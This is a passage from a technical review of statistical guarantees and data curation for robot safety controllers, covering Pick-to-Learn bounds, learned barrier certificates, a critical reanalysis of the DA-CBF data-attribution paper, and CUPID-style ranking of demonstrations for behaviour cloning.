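P2L requires the engineer to fix the learning algorithm, the ranking rule and the initial result without looking at the N samples. An engineer who tries five ranking rules and reports the one with the fewest picks has to divide δ by five. The bound depends only logarithmically on δ, so with 20 picks it rises from 4.4 to just 4.6 per cent.

P2L doesn't need a separate test set, but researchers often set aside part of the data to train the initial result, and those samples no longer count towards N. In a digit-recognition test with 1,000 images, Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti got their best P2L bound, 14.3 per cent, by setting aside half of the images. An ordinary test set gave a bound of 12.9 per cent. P2L made fewer errors on new images (7.2 against 7.9 per cent) but took two minutes instead of five seconds.

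*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) notes that the original bound holds only if the result handles every unpicked sample. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues remove this restriction. Their extended version may stop at any point, and its formula uses the number of picks plus the number of remaining failures. If the engineer stops after 20 picks with 10 failures left, the bound is 5.7 per cent, the same as for 30 picks.

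Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the general formula cannot be improved using preference alone. They construct a selection rule for random numbers between 0 and 1 whose probability of change is just above the bound whenever the rule picks fewer than N samples. The probability exceeds the bound in nearly a fraction δ of all datasets, the most the theorem allows.

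Their example is artificial because it picks every sample in almost all other datasets. It does not show that the bound is close to the true risk for a real robot. According to Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, the slack comes mainly from samples that the current result already handles but that would still change the picks. Better initial results and ranking rules can reduce this slack.

The example also shows that the confidence level applies to the whole procedure, including datasets that lead to many picks. An engineer who sees 20 picks cannot conclude that the bound is 99.9 per cent certain to hold for datasets with exactly 20 picks. In the constructed example, it fails for all such datasets, although only by a tiny amount.

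### Results in control problems

For a controller, one sample usually consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind. P2L must compute how each new controller would have performed under every recorded sequence, which normally requires a simulator. If the simulator is wrong, the bound applies to the simulated robot and may not hold for the real one.

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues tested P2L on several simulated problems. In one, a drone had to reach a target while avoiding forbidden zones in gusty wind. The established method for this task divides the state space into cells, estimates an interval for the probability of moving from one cell to another, and plans for the worst case within those intervals. Its guarantee requires the intervals to contain the true probabilities, which makes them wide when data are scarce. P2L used the same planner with narrower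 intervals, because its guarantee does not depend on them.

With 50 recorded wind sequences, P2L certified an average success probability of over 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the established method. But a guarantee of 64 per cent still permits more than one failed flight in three. P2L picked the failed flights in an arbitrary fixed order here, so a better rule might need fewer picks.

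A second test concerned reachability, the question of which states a system can end up in. Each method used 2,000 final states of an oscillator to construct a region meant to contain new ones. P2L set 200 states aside for an initial region and then certified that, on average, at most 3.4 per cent of new states would fall outside the final region. The typical region had an area of 0.36 with P2L, compared with 0.41 with either a test set or conformal prediction, which sets its limit from held-back data. The guarantees from those two methods were the same as P2L's or slightly weaker. A smaller region makes it easier to show that the system avoids an obstacle.

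The third comparison was with PAC-Bayes, a method that bounds the risk of controllers drawn from a learned probability distribution. The task was to keep the cost of a simple linear system below a threshold. With 128 samples, P2L gave an average risk bound of 29.4 per cent and PAC-Bayes gave 35.3 per cent. The actual risks were 16.4 and 17.9 per cent, so P2L's bound was almost twice its actual risk.

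All these bounds apply to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose the starting positions are spread evenly over a metre of track, and the certificate fails only for starts in the last two centimetres before the wall, so the risk is 2 per cent. If the robot later works only in the last ten centimetres, the certificate will fail for a fifth of its starts, although the bound still holds for the original distribution.

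The bound also applies to one run at a time, so if the true risk is 4.4 per cent per run, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent runs is 59 per cent. Successive states in a run depend on each other, so a run with 1,000 time steps counts as one sample, and engineers cannot lower the bound by counting each time step separately.

### Certificates learned from trajectories

Rickard and colleagues apply the idea behind P2L to learned certificates. They do not need a model of the robot, only a set of independent trajectories. Their safety certificate V has the opposite sign to h: it must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. In addition, each of the T steps in a trajectory must satisfy

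V(next state) − V(present state) < (lowest V in the unsafe set − highest V in the starting set)/T

so V cannot climb to the level of the unsafe set within the time allowed. Suppose the robot on the track starts at x = 0.5 or further from the wall, and must not reach x = 1 within ten steps. With V = x − 0.5, the highest starting value is 0 and the lowest unsafe value is 0.5. The condition then says that the robot may advance by less than five centimetres per step.

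The first two conditions do not depend on the trajectories, and the algorithm checks them at a dense set of fixed points. For the third, it trains a neural network by gradient descent and picks trajectories along the way. It picks a trajectory if the network handles it at least as badly as the worst one picked so far, and if correcting it would move the network's parameters in a conflicting direction. Unlike P2L, the algorithm does not restart training after each pick. Rickard and colleagues prove that it still has the preference property, so the number of picks again bounds the risk.

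When training ends with conditions still violated, a second algorithm removes the picked trajectories from the data and trains again, repeating this until the certificate holds for all that remain. An engineer can get a valid-looking certificate this way by discarding difficult data, but the removed trajectories count as picks in the formula, so the bound becomes weaker with each trajectory removed.

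The tests used 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 99.999 per cent. Rickard and colleagues also computed a bound without a certificate, by counting the trajectories that entered the unsafe set.

| Simulated system | Risk bound with certificate | Risk bound from counting | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Eight state variables | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0 |
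| Two state variables, larger unsafe set | 38.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

The system with eight variables was easier than those with two. The algorithm finished in 0.3 seconds on it but took over two hours on the first system, probably because the first system's trajectories move towards the unsafe set before they turn away. The number of samples the algorithm picks depends on how hard it is to separate safe from unsafe behaviour, and that difficulty need not grow with the number of variables.

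In the third system, some trajectories enter the unsafe set. According to the formula, a bound of 38.8 per cent corresponds to about 300 picked or removed trajectories out of 1,000, although only about 1 per cent of runs are unsafe. Counting the unsafe runs gives a far better bound in three seconds instead of five hours, so an engineer who only wants to know how often this controller fails should do that. The certificate has other uses, and Rickard and colleagues hope to design controllers with it but have not yet done so.

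Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with one that certifies every trajectory of a system, not just most of them. For a simulated motor, that method needed 257,149 samples and a known limit on how quickly the certificate conditions can change, while theirs needed 1,000 samples and no such limit. Both results held with 99 per cent confidence, but theirs allows a risk of 1 per cent, and this weaker guarantee is largely why it needed fewer samples.

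### Choosing states before their outcomes are known

P2L needs the outcome of every sample in advance to find the worst one. If each outcome requires an expensive simulation or flight, engineers would rather test only a few informative states. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) extends P2L to this case.

Their example is a race between two simulated drones. A learned function h estimates which states allow one drone to overtake the other and approach a gate without breaking a constraint. It should be positive where the drone's policy succeeds and negative where it fails. These estimates contain errors, so the researchers test selected states in simulation and correct h.

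Standard bounds assume that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities do not depend on their order. This assumption fails if the algorithm chooses each state based on earlier results. Suppose h is wrong for 2 per cent of all states, nearly all of them close to the boundary between success and failure. An algorithm that tests only boundary states may find errors in 30 per cent of its tests, and after some corrections it may find none, but neither number estimates the error rate over all states.

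Approximate P2L deals with this by drawing a large pool of random states before it starts. It may test only states from this pool, so the pool remains an independent sample. Since the true errors are unknown, the algorithm ranks the states by an estimated error, which is highest where h is close to zero. It adds a safety allowance to this estimate, computed by conformal prediction from a separate calibration set of tested states. In each round it tests the state with the highest adjusted estimate, adds the outcome to the training data and updates h. It stops when all remaining estimates are below a threshold.

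The risk is now the probability that h predicts the wrong outcome for a random state. With a probability of at least 1 − β − δ, the risk is no higher than

ε(k) + α + ε_α

Here ε(k) is the bound from the 2023 version of P2L for k tested states. The terms α and ε_α allow for states whose errors the adjusted estimate misses, and β is the accepted probability that the calibration set is misleading.

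The simulations varied only two to four of the 12 state variables. Deglurkar and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, which keep the learned function and change only the threshold for counting a state as safe. With two variables, the new method used a pool of 4,000 states and a calibration set of 112. Its risk bound was about 10 per cent, of which 8 percentage points were the conformal allowance. The other 2 points correspond to roughly 40 tested states. Adding the calibration set and 40 initial samples brings the total to about 190 tests.

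One of the two earlier methods gave a bound of 5 per cent, and the most cautious version of the other gave 1 per cent or less but used the most samples. These bounds cover only unsafe states that the method wrongly accepts, while the new bound also covers safe states that it wrongly rejects. The new method balanced the two kinds of error better, especially when the shape of the learned function was poor. With four variables, its bound rose to 21 per cent. The comparisons exclude failed runs, including any that needed more than 70 rounds.

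Choosing states near the boundary took about as many tests as choosing them at random and gave nearly the same bound, although the final set was usually more accurate. The stopping rule may explain the similarity. The researchers shrink the estimated errors by 5 per cent in each round so that the loop can end. With the published settings for two variables, this takes about 37 rounds even if h is already perfect. The bound depends on the number of tested states, so it does not reflect that the model learned more from boundary states.

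Another problem is that the final h depends on the calibration set, but the conformal step in the proof requires them to be independent. The same 112 calibration states help to set the allowance in every round, so they influence which states the algorithm tests and when it stops. With these settings, the loop can end only when h is wrong on at most four of the 112. Deglurkar and colleagues call the dependence "quite weak" and rely on their simulations to support this.

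Engineers could avoid the problem by testing the finished model on 112 fresh random states. If it were wrong on four of them, they could say with 90 per cent confidence that its risk is at most 7 per cent. The more complicated method certifies a bound of 10 per cent at about the same confidence.

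## Removing samples that harm a learned safety predictor

Pick-to-Learn adds the samples that the current result handles worst, whereas Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, delete samples that they estimate make a safety predictor worse. The predictor is a neural network that estimates how dangerous a given safety filter setting would be in the robot's present situation. Their method, DA-CBF, scores each training sample by its effect on the most dangerous cases, removes the top 10 per cent and retrains the network. They report a much lower prediction error and fewer collisions, but it is unclear from their formulas and sample counts whether deleting harmful data caused either result.

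### Predicting which filter settings are safe

In most of the earlier examples, the motor set the robot's speed. If it sets acceleration instead, the command first appears in the second derivative of h, and the filter's condition needs two gains, γ₀ and γ₁:

d²h/dt² + (γ₀ + γ₁)·dh/dt + γ₀γ₁h ≥ 0

The left side is the constraint margin ψ. When the robot on the track is half a metre from the wall and approaches at speed γ₀h with no drift, the condition requires it to brake at γ₀²h or more. With γ₀ = 1, the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. With γ₀ = 2, it travels at 1 metre per second and must brake at 2 metres per second squared. If it can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, the filter has no allowed command in the second case. Higher gains therefore let the robot move faster but can make the filter infeasible.

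Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, choose the gains while the robot is moving, because the best gains depend on the situation. They train an ensemble of networks to evaluate many candidate pairs of gains, since a network that directly outputs one pair could give a wrong answer with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. The controller rejects candidates for which the networks' predictions differ too much or the risk of a bad outcome is too high, then applies the remaining candidate with the best predicted performance. Each choice only has to be safe over a short prediction horizon, because the controller soon chooses again.

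Li, Li and Chen build on an earlier version of this pipeline. Their network predicts the safety loss Φ for a state and a pair of gains:

Φ = λ₁e^(−λ₂ψ)/D

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are design constants, and D is larger when the obstacle is far away or the robot is not heading towards it. The safety loss rises exponentially as the margin ψ falls.

### How much prediction error the controller can tolerate

If the network mispredicts the safety loss, the controller may choose the wrong gains. Li, Li and Chen compare the controller with an oracle, an imaginary controller with access to the true safety loss, and bound the difference in two steps.

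They first limit how far the gains can move. The original pipeline jumps from one candidate to another when a prediction crosses a threshold. They replace this rule with a weighted average of all candidates that gives less weight to those with higher predicted loss. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, the gains differ from the oracle's by at most L_M·ε, where L_M depends on the range of the gains and on how strongly the weights respond to predicted danger.

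They then assume that the margin changes by at most L_ψ per unit of change in the gains. Together, the two limits give

ψ(learned controller) ≥ ψ(oracle) − L_ψL_M·ε

If the oracle's margin is at least δ_min at every state, the learned controller's margin cannot become negative as long as

ε ≤ δ_min/(L_ψL_M)

With the published constants, L_ψ = 3.8 and L_M = 1.41, an oracle margin of 10 gives a prediction error budget of 10/(3.8 × 1.41), or 1.87.

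A real controller updates its command at intervals Δt, so the remaining margin also has to cover any change in the margin between updates. If the margin changes at a rate of at most V, the theorem requires Δt ≤ (δ_min − L_ψL_M·ε)/V. With an oracle margin of 10, an error of 1 and a rate of 100 per second, the longest interval is 46 milliseconds.

### Scoring samples by their gradients

To decide which samples to delete, Li, Li and Chen use TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced. Gradient descent trains a network in many small steps. A step on a training sample z changes the network's weights w to w − η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the training loss, ∇ℓ(z) is its gradient with respect to the weights and η is the step size. To first order, the loss on another case z′ then changes by

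ℓ(z′) after the step − ℓ(z′) before the step ≈ −η∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z)

TracIn adds up the resulting reductions over all steps that used z:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z)

A positive score therefore means training on z lowered the loss on z′. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usual version sums the products over a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints.

The leave-one-out effect of a sample is the loss on z′ after training without the sample, minus the loss after training with it. A positive value again means the sample helped. The two measures can disagree. Garima and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains two copies of a sample, deleting one may have no effect, even though the pair strongly influenced training.

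A predictor with a single weight shows how both measures work. Suppose the weight is the predicted safety loss at one position with one pair of gains. Of 100 training samples from that position, 98 have a safety loss of 1 and two have a safety loss of 11. The prediction that minimises squared error is their mean, 1.2. If the training loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the prediction minus the label.

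For a dangerous new case with a true safety loss of 11, a training sample labelled 11 gives a product of (−9.8)·(−9.8) = 96, and an ordinary sample gives 0.2·(−9.8), or about −2. The dangerous sample helps the network predict danger, while the ordinary samples pull the prediction down. Leave-one-out gives the same signs. Removing one of the dangerous samples lowers the prediction to 1.1 and raises the training loss on the new case from 48 to 49.

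DA-CBF's safety score is the average TracIn score of a sample over the high-risk cases, those with the highest true safety loss. The method also computes self-influence, the TracIn score of a sample with itself:

Σ η‖∇ℓ(z)‖²

Self-influence is never negative, and it is large for samples that are hard for the network to fit. The final score is a weighted sum of the safety score, with weight 0.7, and self-influence, with weight 0.3.

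### Reported results

Li, Li and Chen simulated 1,500 short runs of a wheeled robot near an obstacle, with random distances, speeds, headings and gains. The robot succeeded in 1,264 runs and collided or got stuck in the other 236. They used 70 per cent of the samples for training and the rest for testing. The predictor was an ensemble of three small networks. The middle column below shows how many of the 1,050 training samples should remain after each removal.

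| Share removed | Samples that should remain | Samples reported | Root mean square error (RMSE) on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 | 1,050 | 4.39 |
| 5% | 998 | 698 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 945 | 661 | 2.83 |
| 15% | 893 | 625 | 2.82 |
| 20% | 840 | 588 | 2.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the first 5 per cent of samples. When 10 per cent are removed, the safety score alone gives an error of 3.01, self-influence alone gives 3.52 and the combination gives 2.83.

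The driving tests compared four controllers: one with low fixed gains, one with higher fixed gains, and the adaptive controller with and without curated data. In 20 runs with a single obstacle, the two adaptive controllers behaved identically. In a standard layout with several obstacles, only the controller with low fixed gains had collisions. In a scene with 16 obstacles, the curated controller had no collisions, the uncurated one had three, and the fixed-gain controllers had two and three.

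Only the last result suggests that curation improves driving, and it comes from one scene. Li, Li and Chen do not report repeating that scene or training each network more than once, so a different random start could have changed the count. The fixed gains were 0.01 and 0.35, both below the training data's range of 0.5 to 2.5. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed gain would also have avoided the obstacles.

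### The sign of the score

Li, Li and Chen treat a positive safety score as evidence of harm and remove the samples with the highest scores. According to their Proposition 2, the score approximately equals the high-risk error with a sample minus the error without it. The gradient step above gives the opposite sign. Garima and colleagues call samples with positive scores "proponents" because they reduce the loss, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets the product the same way.

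The published proof also supports the opposite sign. In the proof, the score equals the loss without a sample's gradient step minus the loss with it, whereas Proposition 2 reverses the order of subtraction. The conclusion that Proposition 2 has the wrong sign is an inference, but it follows directly from the printed equations.

The distribution of the scores fits this conclusion. Li, Li and Chen report that 80.8 per cent of the training samples have positive scores and describe them as harmful. It would be strange if four fifths of the data made the predictions worse. Under the original interpretation, a positive score means that a sample reduces the loss on high-risk cases, as most samples should if training works. Garima and colleagues prove that, when each training step uses one sample, the exact influences of all samples add up to the total reduction in loss during training.

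The reversal may come from influence functions, an older method that estimates how the result would change if a sample had more weight. Their standard formula begins with a minus sign, so a positive value does mean harm. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team on controllers trained by behaviour cloning, uses that convention. This is a guess, since neither paper discusses the difference.

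The program may also have used the correct sign despite the error in the printed formula. If it followed the formula, it would have deleted the most helpful samples first. In the example with one weight, both parts of the score are highest for the two samples labelled 11. Without them, the prediction falls from 1.2 to 1, and the network underestimates the danger even more.

### How closely TracIn matches retraining

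Even with the correct sign, TracIn may rank the samples poorly. Li, Li and Chen calculate that it differs from the leave-one-out effect by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the squared gradient, but their calculation covers only ten checkpoints. With 1,050 samples, batches of 32 and 200 passes through the data, training took about 6,600 steps, and each sample was used in about 200 of them. This suggests that the bound omits most of these steps and the effect of an early change on later steps.

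They also trained the network with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps, whereas the TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent. The ideal version of TracIn assumes one sample per step and no momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Garima and colleagues note that the formula for the weight change should be adapted to the optimiser.

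In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the optimiser matters when predicting the effect of removing a sample. They repeatedly left one sample out of one training step, finished training, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. One test trained a small network on handwritten digits with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, at the same learning rate as DA-CBF. Scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real effects, and scores that modelled AdamW correctly reached only 0.29. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the correlations rose to 0.72 and 0.79.

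Unlike TracIn, the method that Deng and colleagues tested also tracks how a change affects later steps. Their figures come from a classification task and may not carry over to a safety predictor, but they are a reason to test the ranking by retraining. Li, Li and Chen also acknowledge that their argument covers removing one sample, not the interactions between about 100 samples removed together.

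### Which cases the test error measures

The high-risk cases that determine the scores come from the test set. Li, Li and Chen define them as test cases whose safety loss is above the 75th percentile, and report using 68. A quarter of 450 test cases would be about 112, and they do not explain the difference. If the program removed samples that harmed predictions on these cases, it chose the training data using the same cases later used to measure its success, and the improvement on new cases would probably be smaller.

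Li, Li and Chen may also have used the test error to tune the weights, 0.7 and 0.3. They describe the weights as tuned but do not mention a separate validation set.

More seriously, the sample counts in the table are lower than the removal percentages imply. Removing 10 per cent of 1,050 samples should leave 945, but the paper gives 661. This count and the other three are each 70 per cent of the number that should remain, rounded down. The program most likely split the curated data 70/30 a second time. The paper does not mention a second split, and the baseline count of 1,050 shows no such reduction.

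If the remaining 30 per cent then served as the test set, the networks faced different test cases. The new test set would also lack the samples with the highest scores, which tend to be the hardest to predict. Suppose the baseline has an RMSE of 11 on the hardest tenth of its test cases and 2.83 on the rest. Its overall RMSE is then

√(0.1 × 11² + 0.9 × 2.83²) = 4.39

In this example, which uses invented figures for the two groups, deleting the hardest tenth of the test set lowers the RMSE to 2.83 without changing the network. An easier test set could therefore explain the whole improvement.

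Alternatively, the second split may have only set aside validation data, and every network may have been tested on the original 450 cases. In that case, the curated network did better than the baseline with 37 per cent fewer training samples. The comparison would still need a network trained on 661 randomly chosen samples, because some of the difference could be due to chance.

In either case, the reported RMSE covers the whole test set. Although the aim was to predict high-risk cases better, Li, Li and Chen do not report the error on those cases separately. That error could have risen while the overall error fell, for instance if curation removed examples of rare dangers.

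### What the error budget certifies

The theorem requires a bound on the largest prediction error in the whole operating region, but the RMSE is an average. An RMSE of 2.83 over 450 cases could come from 449 exact predictions and one error of 60.

The largest error is always at least as large as the RMSE. If the published RMSE measures the safety loss in the same units as the theorem, the largest error is therefore at least 4.39 before curation and 2.83 after it. Both exceed 1.87, the largest error allowed with an oracle margin of 10. The condition may not hold, because the network also predicts a second quantity and the paper does not specify whether the RMSE includes it.

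Li, Li and Chen nevertheless report that, at a margin of 10, the probability of forward invariance is at least 74 per cent for the baseline and at least 93 per cent after curation. These probabilities are over the randomness in training, so a single network could be an exception. But under the same reading of the RMSE, both tested networks exceed the limit, which would happen in at most about 2 per cent of cases if the bounds were correct and the two trainings were independent.

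The paper states that the oracle needs a margin of 78.3 to certify the network before curation and 47.7 after it. Dividing these values by 5.36 gives prediction errors of 14.6 and 8.9, about three times the RMSE values. The paper does not explain where these errors come from. They may be the largest errors in the test set, but even then an untested state could have a larger one.

According to the abstract, DA-CBF expands the certified safe set by 39 per cent. That figure matches the fall in the required margin from 78.3 to 47.7, but this fall does not measure how much the set grows. If the oracle's margin were spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the operating region, the certified share would more than double, from 21.7 to 52.3 per cent. If the oracle's margin never reached 47.7, neither network would have any certified states.

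Li, Li and Chen also report that varying κ, the strength of the selector's response to predicted danger, from 0.1 to 1 changes the required margin by less than 20 per cent. This conflicts with their formula for L_M, which is proportional to κ. By that formula, the margin should increase tenfold for the same prediction error, from about 10 to 96 for the curated network.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle keeps the robot safe from every state in the safe set. A robot with limited brakes cannot meet this assumption. Suppose the robot on the track is 10 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It is still in the safe set but must brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time. With both gains at 1, it can satisfy the filter's condition exactly and still hit the wall after 0.11 seconds. Kim and colleagues instead require the robot to start in a smaller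 inner set that also limits its speed, and they note that this set changes with the gains.

It is also unclear whether the driving tests used the controller in the theorem. Li, Li and Chen acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the original selector with its hard thresholds. But they keep the original uncertainty filters, and they describe the controller in the one-obstacle tests as choosing the most aggressive setting that passes those filters. This fits the original selector better than the weighted average, which suggests that the guarantee may not apply to the 16-obstacle result.

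### Wrong labels and rare dangers

Engineers cannot tell from self-influence alone whether a sample is wrong. In the example with one weight, suppose one of the two samples labelled 11 is a recording error and the other comes from a run on a wet patch of floor, which the network's inputs do not show. Both have a squared gradient of 96, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary sample, so both have the same self-influence, 2,400 times that of an ordinary sample. Deleting both would remove the recording error, but also the only evidence of the wet patch.

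In the original TracIn experiments, Garima and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in a collection of small photographs and ranked all samples by self-influence. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two competing methods. But because only 10 per cent of all labels were wrong, at least half of the samples in that fifth had correct labels. Garima and colleagues assume that a person will inspect the list.

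They also found high self-influence in valid data. In a model of Californian house prices, the highest self-influence values came from densely populated areas. They consider it reasonable for a model to memorise individual examples there. A safety predictor may also need to memorise a rare danger if the dataset contains only one or two examples of it.

A simulator produced all the data for DA-CBF. Li, Li and Chen expect the data to contain noisy labels near the safety boundary and numerical outliers, but they do not report checking the removed samples for errors. Since the safety loss rises exponentially as the margin falls, some of the hardest samples to fit were probably correct records of dangerous states.

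Engineers using a simulator can rerun each suspicious sample with a smaller time step. If the label changes, they can correct it. Otherwise, they should keep the sample and generate more like it. For data from a real robot, they need to inspect the recording, because repeating a dangerous run may be unacceptable.

### A sound test of the removal rule

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by dividing the data once, before any training. With 1,500 samples, they could use 900 for training, 300 for scoring and 300 for the final test. Deng and colleagues also score samples on a held-out validation set when they select data for retraining. Engineers must test every network on the same test set and keep the difficult cases in it.

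Removing 10 per cent of the training samples leaves 810. Engineers should train networks on the following datasets and choose all settings before they look at the test results:

- all 900 samples;
- 810 samples after random removal, repeated with different draws;
- 810 samples after removing those with the highest combined scores, as the published formula specifies;
- 810 samples after the same removal with the sign of the safety score reversed;
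- 810 samples after removing those with the highest training loss.

Removing random samples shows how much the error changes when the samples are not chosen for any shared property. Reversing the sign of the safety scores tests whether a positive score indicates that a sample helps or harms. Comparing against removal of the samples with the highest training loss shows whether the gradient scores improve on that simpler rule.

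Each comparison also needs several random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the order of the samples. *IF-CPS* planted faulty demonstrations in the data and compared the scores of several methods over three seeds. In one test with a simulated drone, one method's detection score averaged 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard deviation was 0.47, so a single seed could have made the method look excellent or useless.

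The results should include the error on high-risk cases and the largest underestimate of the safety loss, because an underestimate can lead the controller to choose gains that are too aggressive. Engineers can also deliberately mislabel a known number of training samples and mark a similar number of correctly labeled samples of rare dangers. If the removal rule deletes both groups at the same rate, it is unsuitable for automatic deletion, even if it lowers the average error.

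The driving test should run both controllers on the same large set of random scenes. Scenes in which both succeed or both collide cannot show which is better. If the two controllers are equally good, the curated one has a 50 per cent chance of doing better in any one scene where their results differ, but only about a 3 per cent chance of doing better in five such scenes in a row.

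## Ranking demonstrations by their effect on a robot policy

Li, Li and Chen score samples for a network that predicts danger. Engineers who use behaviour cloning can apply the same idea to demonstrations by estimating how each one affects the result of the trained robot's whole run, such as whether it completes its task. Published methods rank demonstrations by their effect on task success, but a demonstration that makes success more likely can also make collisions more likely.

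### Why the training loss is a poor guide

Behaviour cloning measures its loss only at the states in the demonstrations. During a run, the policy's actions determine the next state, so a small error can take the robot to states that no demonstration covers. A low loss also means only that the policy copies the demonstrations closely, and the copied strategy may still fail.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware task in which the most common strategy in the demonstrations became unreliable. A robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The operator slid the bin in 80 of the 120 demonstrations, and first picked it up and repositioned it in the other 40. The researchers then changed the bin's mass distribution, which the robot could not see and which made sliding unreliable. The policy had learned to slide every time, so it failed in every run. Ranking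 by training loss would probably have placed the sliding demonstrations higher, as they were smoother and twice as numerous.

Agia and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations by policy loss, but left this method out of their comparisons because it performed poorly. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) adds that a policy with a lower validation loss does not necessarily succeed more often on a real robot.

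### Tracing the return back to a demonstration

CUPID estimates how the policy's expected return would change if one demonstration had slightly more weight in training. The return R of a run is 1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails.

Let ℓ(ξ) be the average loss over the T steps of a demonstration ξ, and let L be the average of these losses over all n demonstrations. Training looks for the policy weights θ that minimise L. If ξ receives an extra weight ε, the new minimum satisfies

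∇L + ε∇ℓ(ξ) = 0

Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 shows how the policy weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The expected return J therefore changes at the rate

Ψ(ξ) = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ)

This is the influence function with the expected return as its target. The difficulty is ∇J, because the return depends on the robot's unknown dynamics. Policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, get around this. The probability of a run τ is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the resulting motions. Only the action probabilities π(a′|s′) depend on θ, so

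∇J = E[R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a′|s′)]

where the sum covers the steps (s′, a′) of the run. Substituting this into Ψ gives

Ψ(ξ) = E[(R(τ)/T) · ΣΣ I(s′, a′; s, a)]

I(s′, a′; s, a) = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓ(s, a)

The double sum pairs every step of the run with every step of the demonstration. The action influence I estimates how much training on the recorded action a in state s raises the log-probability of the action a′ that the robot took in the run. A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and low if it made those in failed runs more likely. A positive score means the demonstration helps, because the score estimates its effect on return rather than on loss.

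Engineers run the policy m times and average over the runs. Removing a demonstration changes the expected return by about −Ψ/n, and adding a new one changes it by about Ψ/n. Engineers filter old data by removing the k demonstrations with the lowest scores, and choose from new data by adding the k with the highest scores.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum with an invertible Hessian, which is rarely true of large neural networks. Agia and colleagues also use diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise and have no simple formula for log π. Substituting the training loss worked poorly, so they replace both log π and ℓ with the squared length of the network's noise prediction. The scores they compute are therefore not exactly those in the formula.

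### What CUPID achieved

The simulated tests used three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark for robot manipulation, with 300 demonstrations of mixed quality per task. Filtering started from about 200 of them and selection from about 100. Each scoring of the demonstrations used 100 evaluation runs. Each reported success rate came from 500 further runs, averaged over three random seeds.

The benefit of curation depended on the task. For lifting an object, about 15 per cent of the data was enough for the best performance. On Square, a moderately difficult task, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. Curation helped most on Transport, which requires two arms. There, using fewer than 100 demonstrations, a variant that gives half the weight to a measure of demonstration quality beat the published diffusion policy. This variant also beat a ranking by human quality labels in three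 of five comparisons.

On a real robot arm, the researchers used 25 runs for scoring and 25 for evaluation. In a rope-tying task with 160 demonstrations, CUPID improved the success rate by 38 per cent, averaged over filtering and selection. In the bin task, success rose from zero to between 84 and 88 per cent because the curated data contained a larger share of pick-and-place demonstrations. The variant with the quality measure kept the sliding strategy because it wrongly scored the pick-and-place demonstrations as poor quality when they only varied more.

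In the third task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if there was a book on top, which then fell. CUPID raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but its size is uncertain because, with 25 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher rate is 64 to 95 per cent.

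The formula does not easily explain the bin result. If every run fails, J is at its minimum, so ∇J is zero and so is every demonstration's true score. The computed scores still separated the two strategies, probably because the gradients of log π average to zero over many runs but the substitute's gradients do not. If so, CUPID removed the demonstrations that most resembled the failed runs. Agia suggests using variance reduction to make the scores less noisy. The most common technique, subtracting the average return, would have made every score in the bin task zero.

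### Scoring demonstrations by validation loss

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score demonstrations by their effect on the loss over a small validation set of successful trajectories. Their method, QoQ, computes the gradient of log π for each step and scales it to length 1, which gives a vector g. The score of a training step is

max g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a)

where the maximum covers all validation steps (s′, a′). Like TracIn, this omits the Hessian. The score of a trajectory is the average over its steps, and engineers keep the trajectories with the highest averages.

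Lee and colleagues take the maximum because a validation step from one behaviour is of little use for judging the value of a training step from another. They keep whole trajectories because, when they selected single steps, they got many near-identical grasping moments and too few reaching motions.

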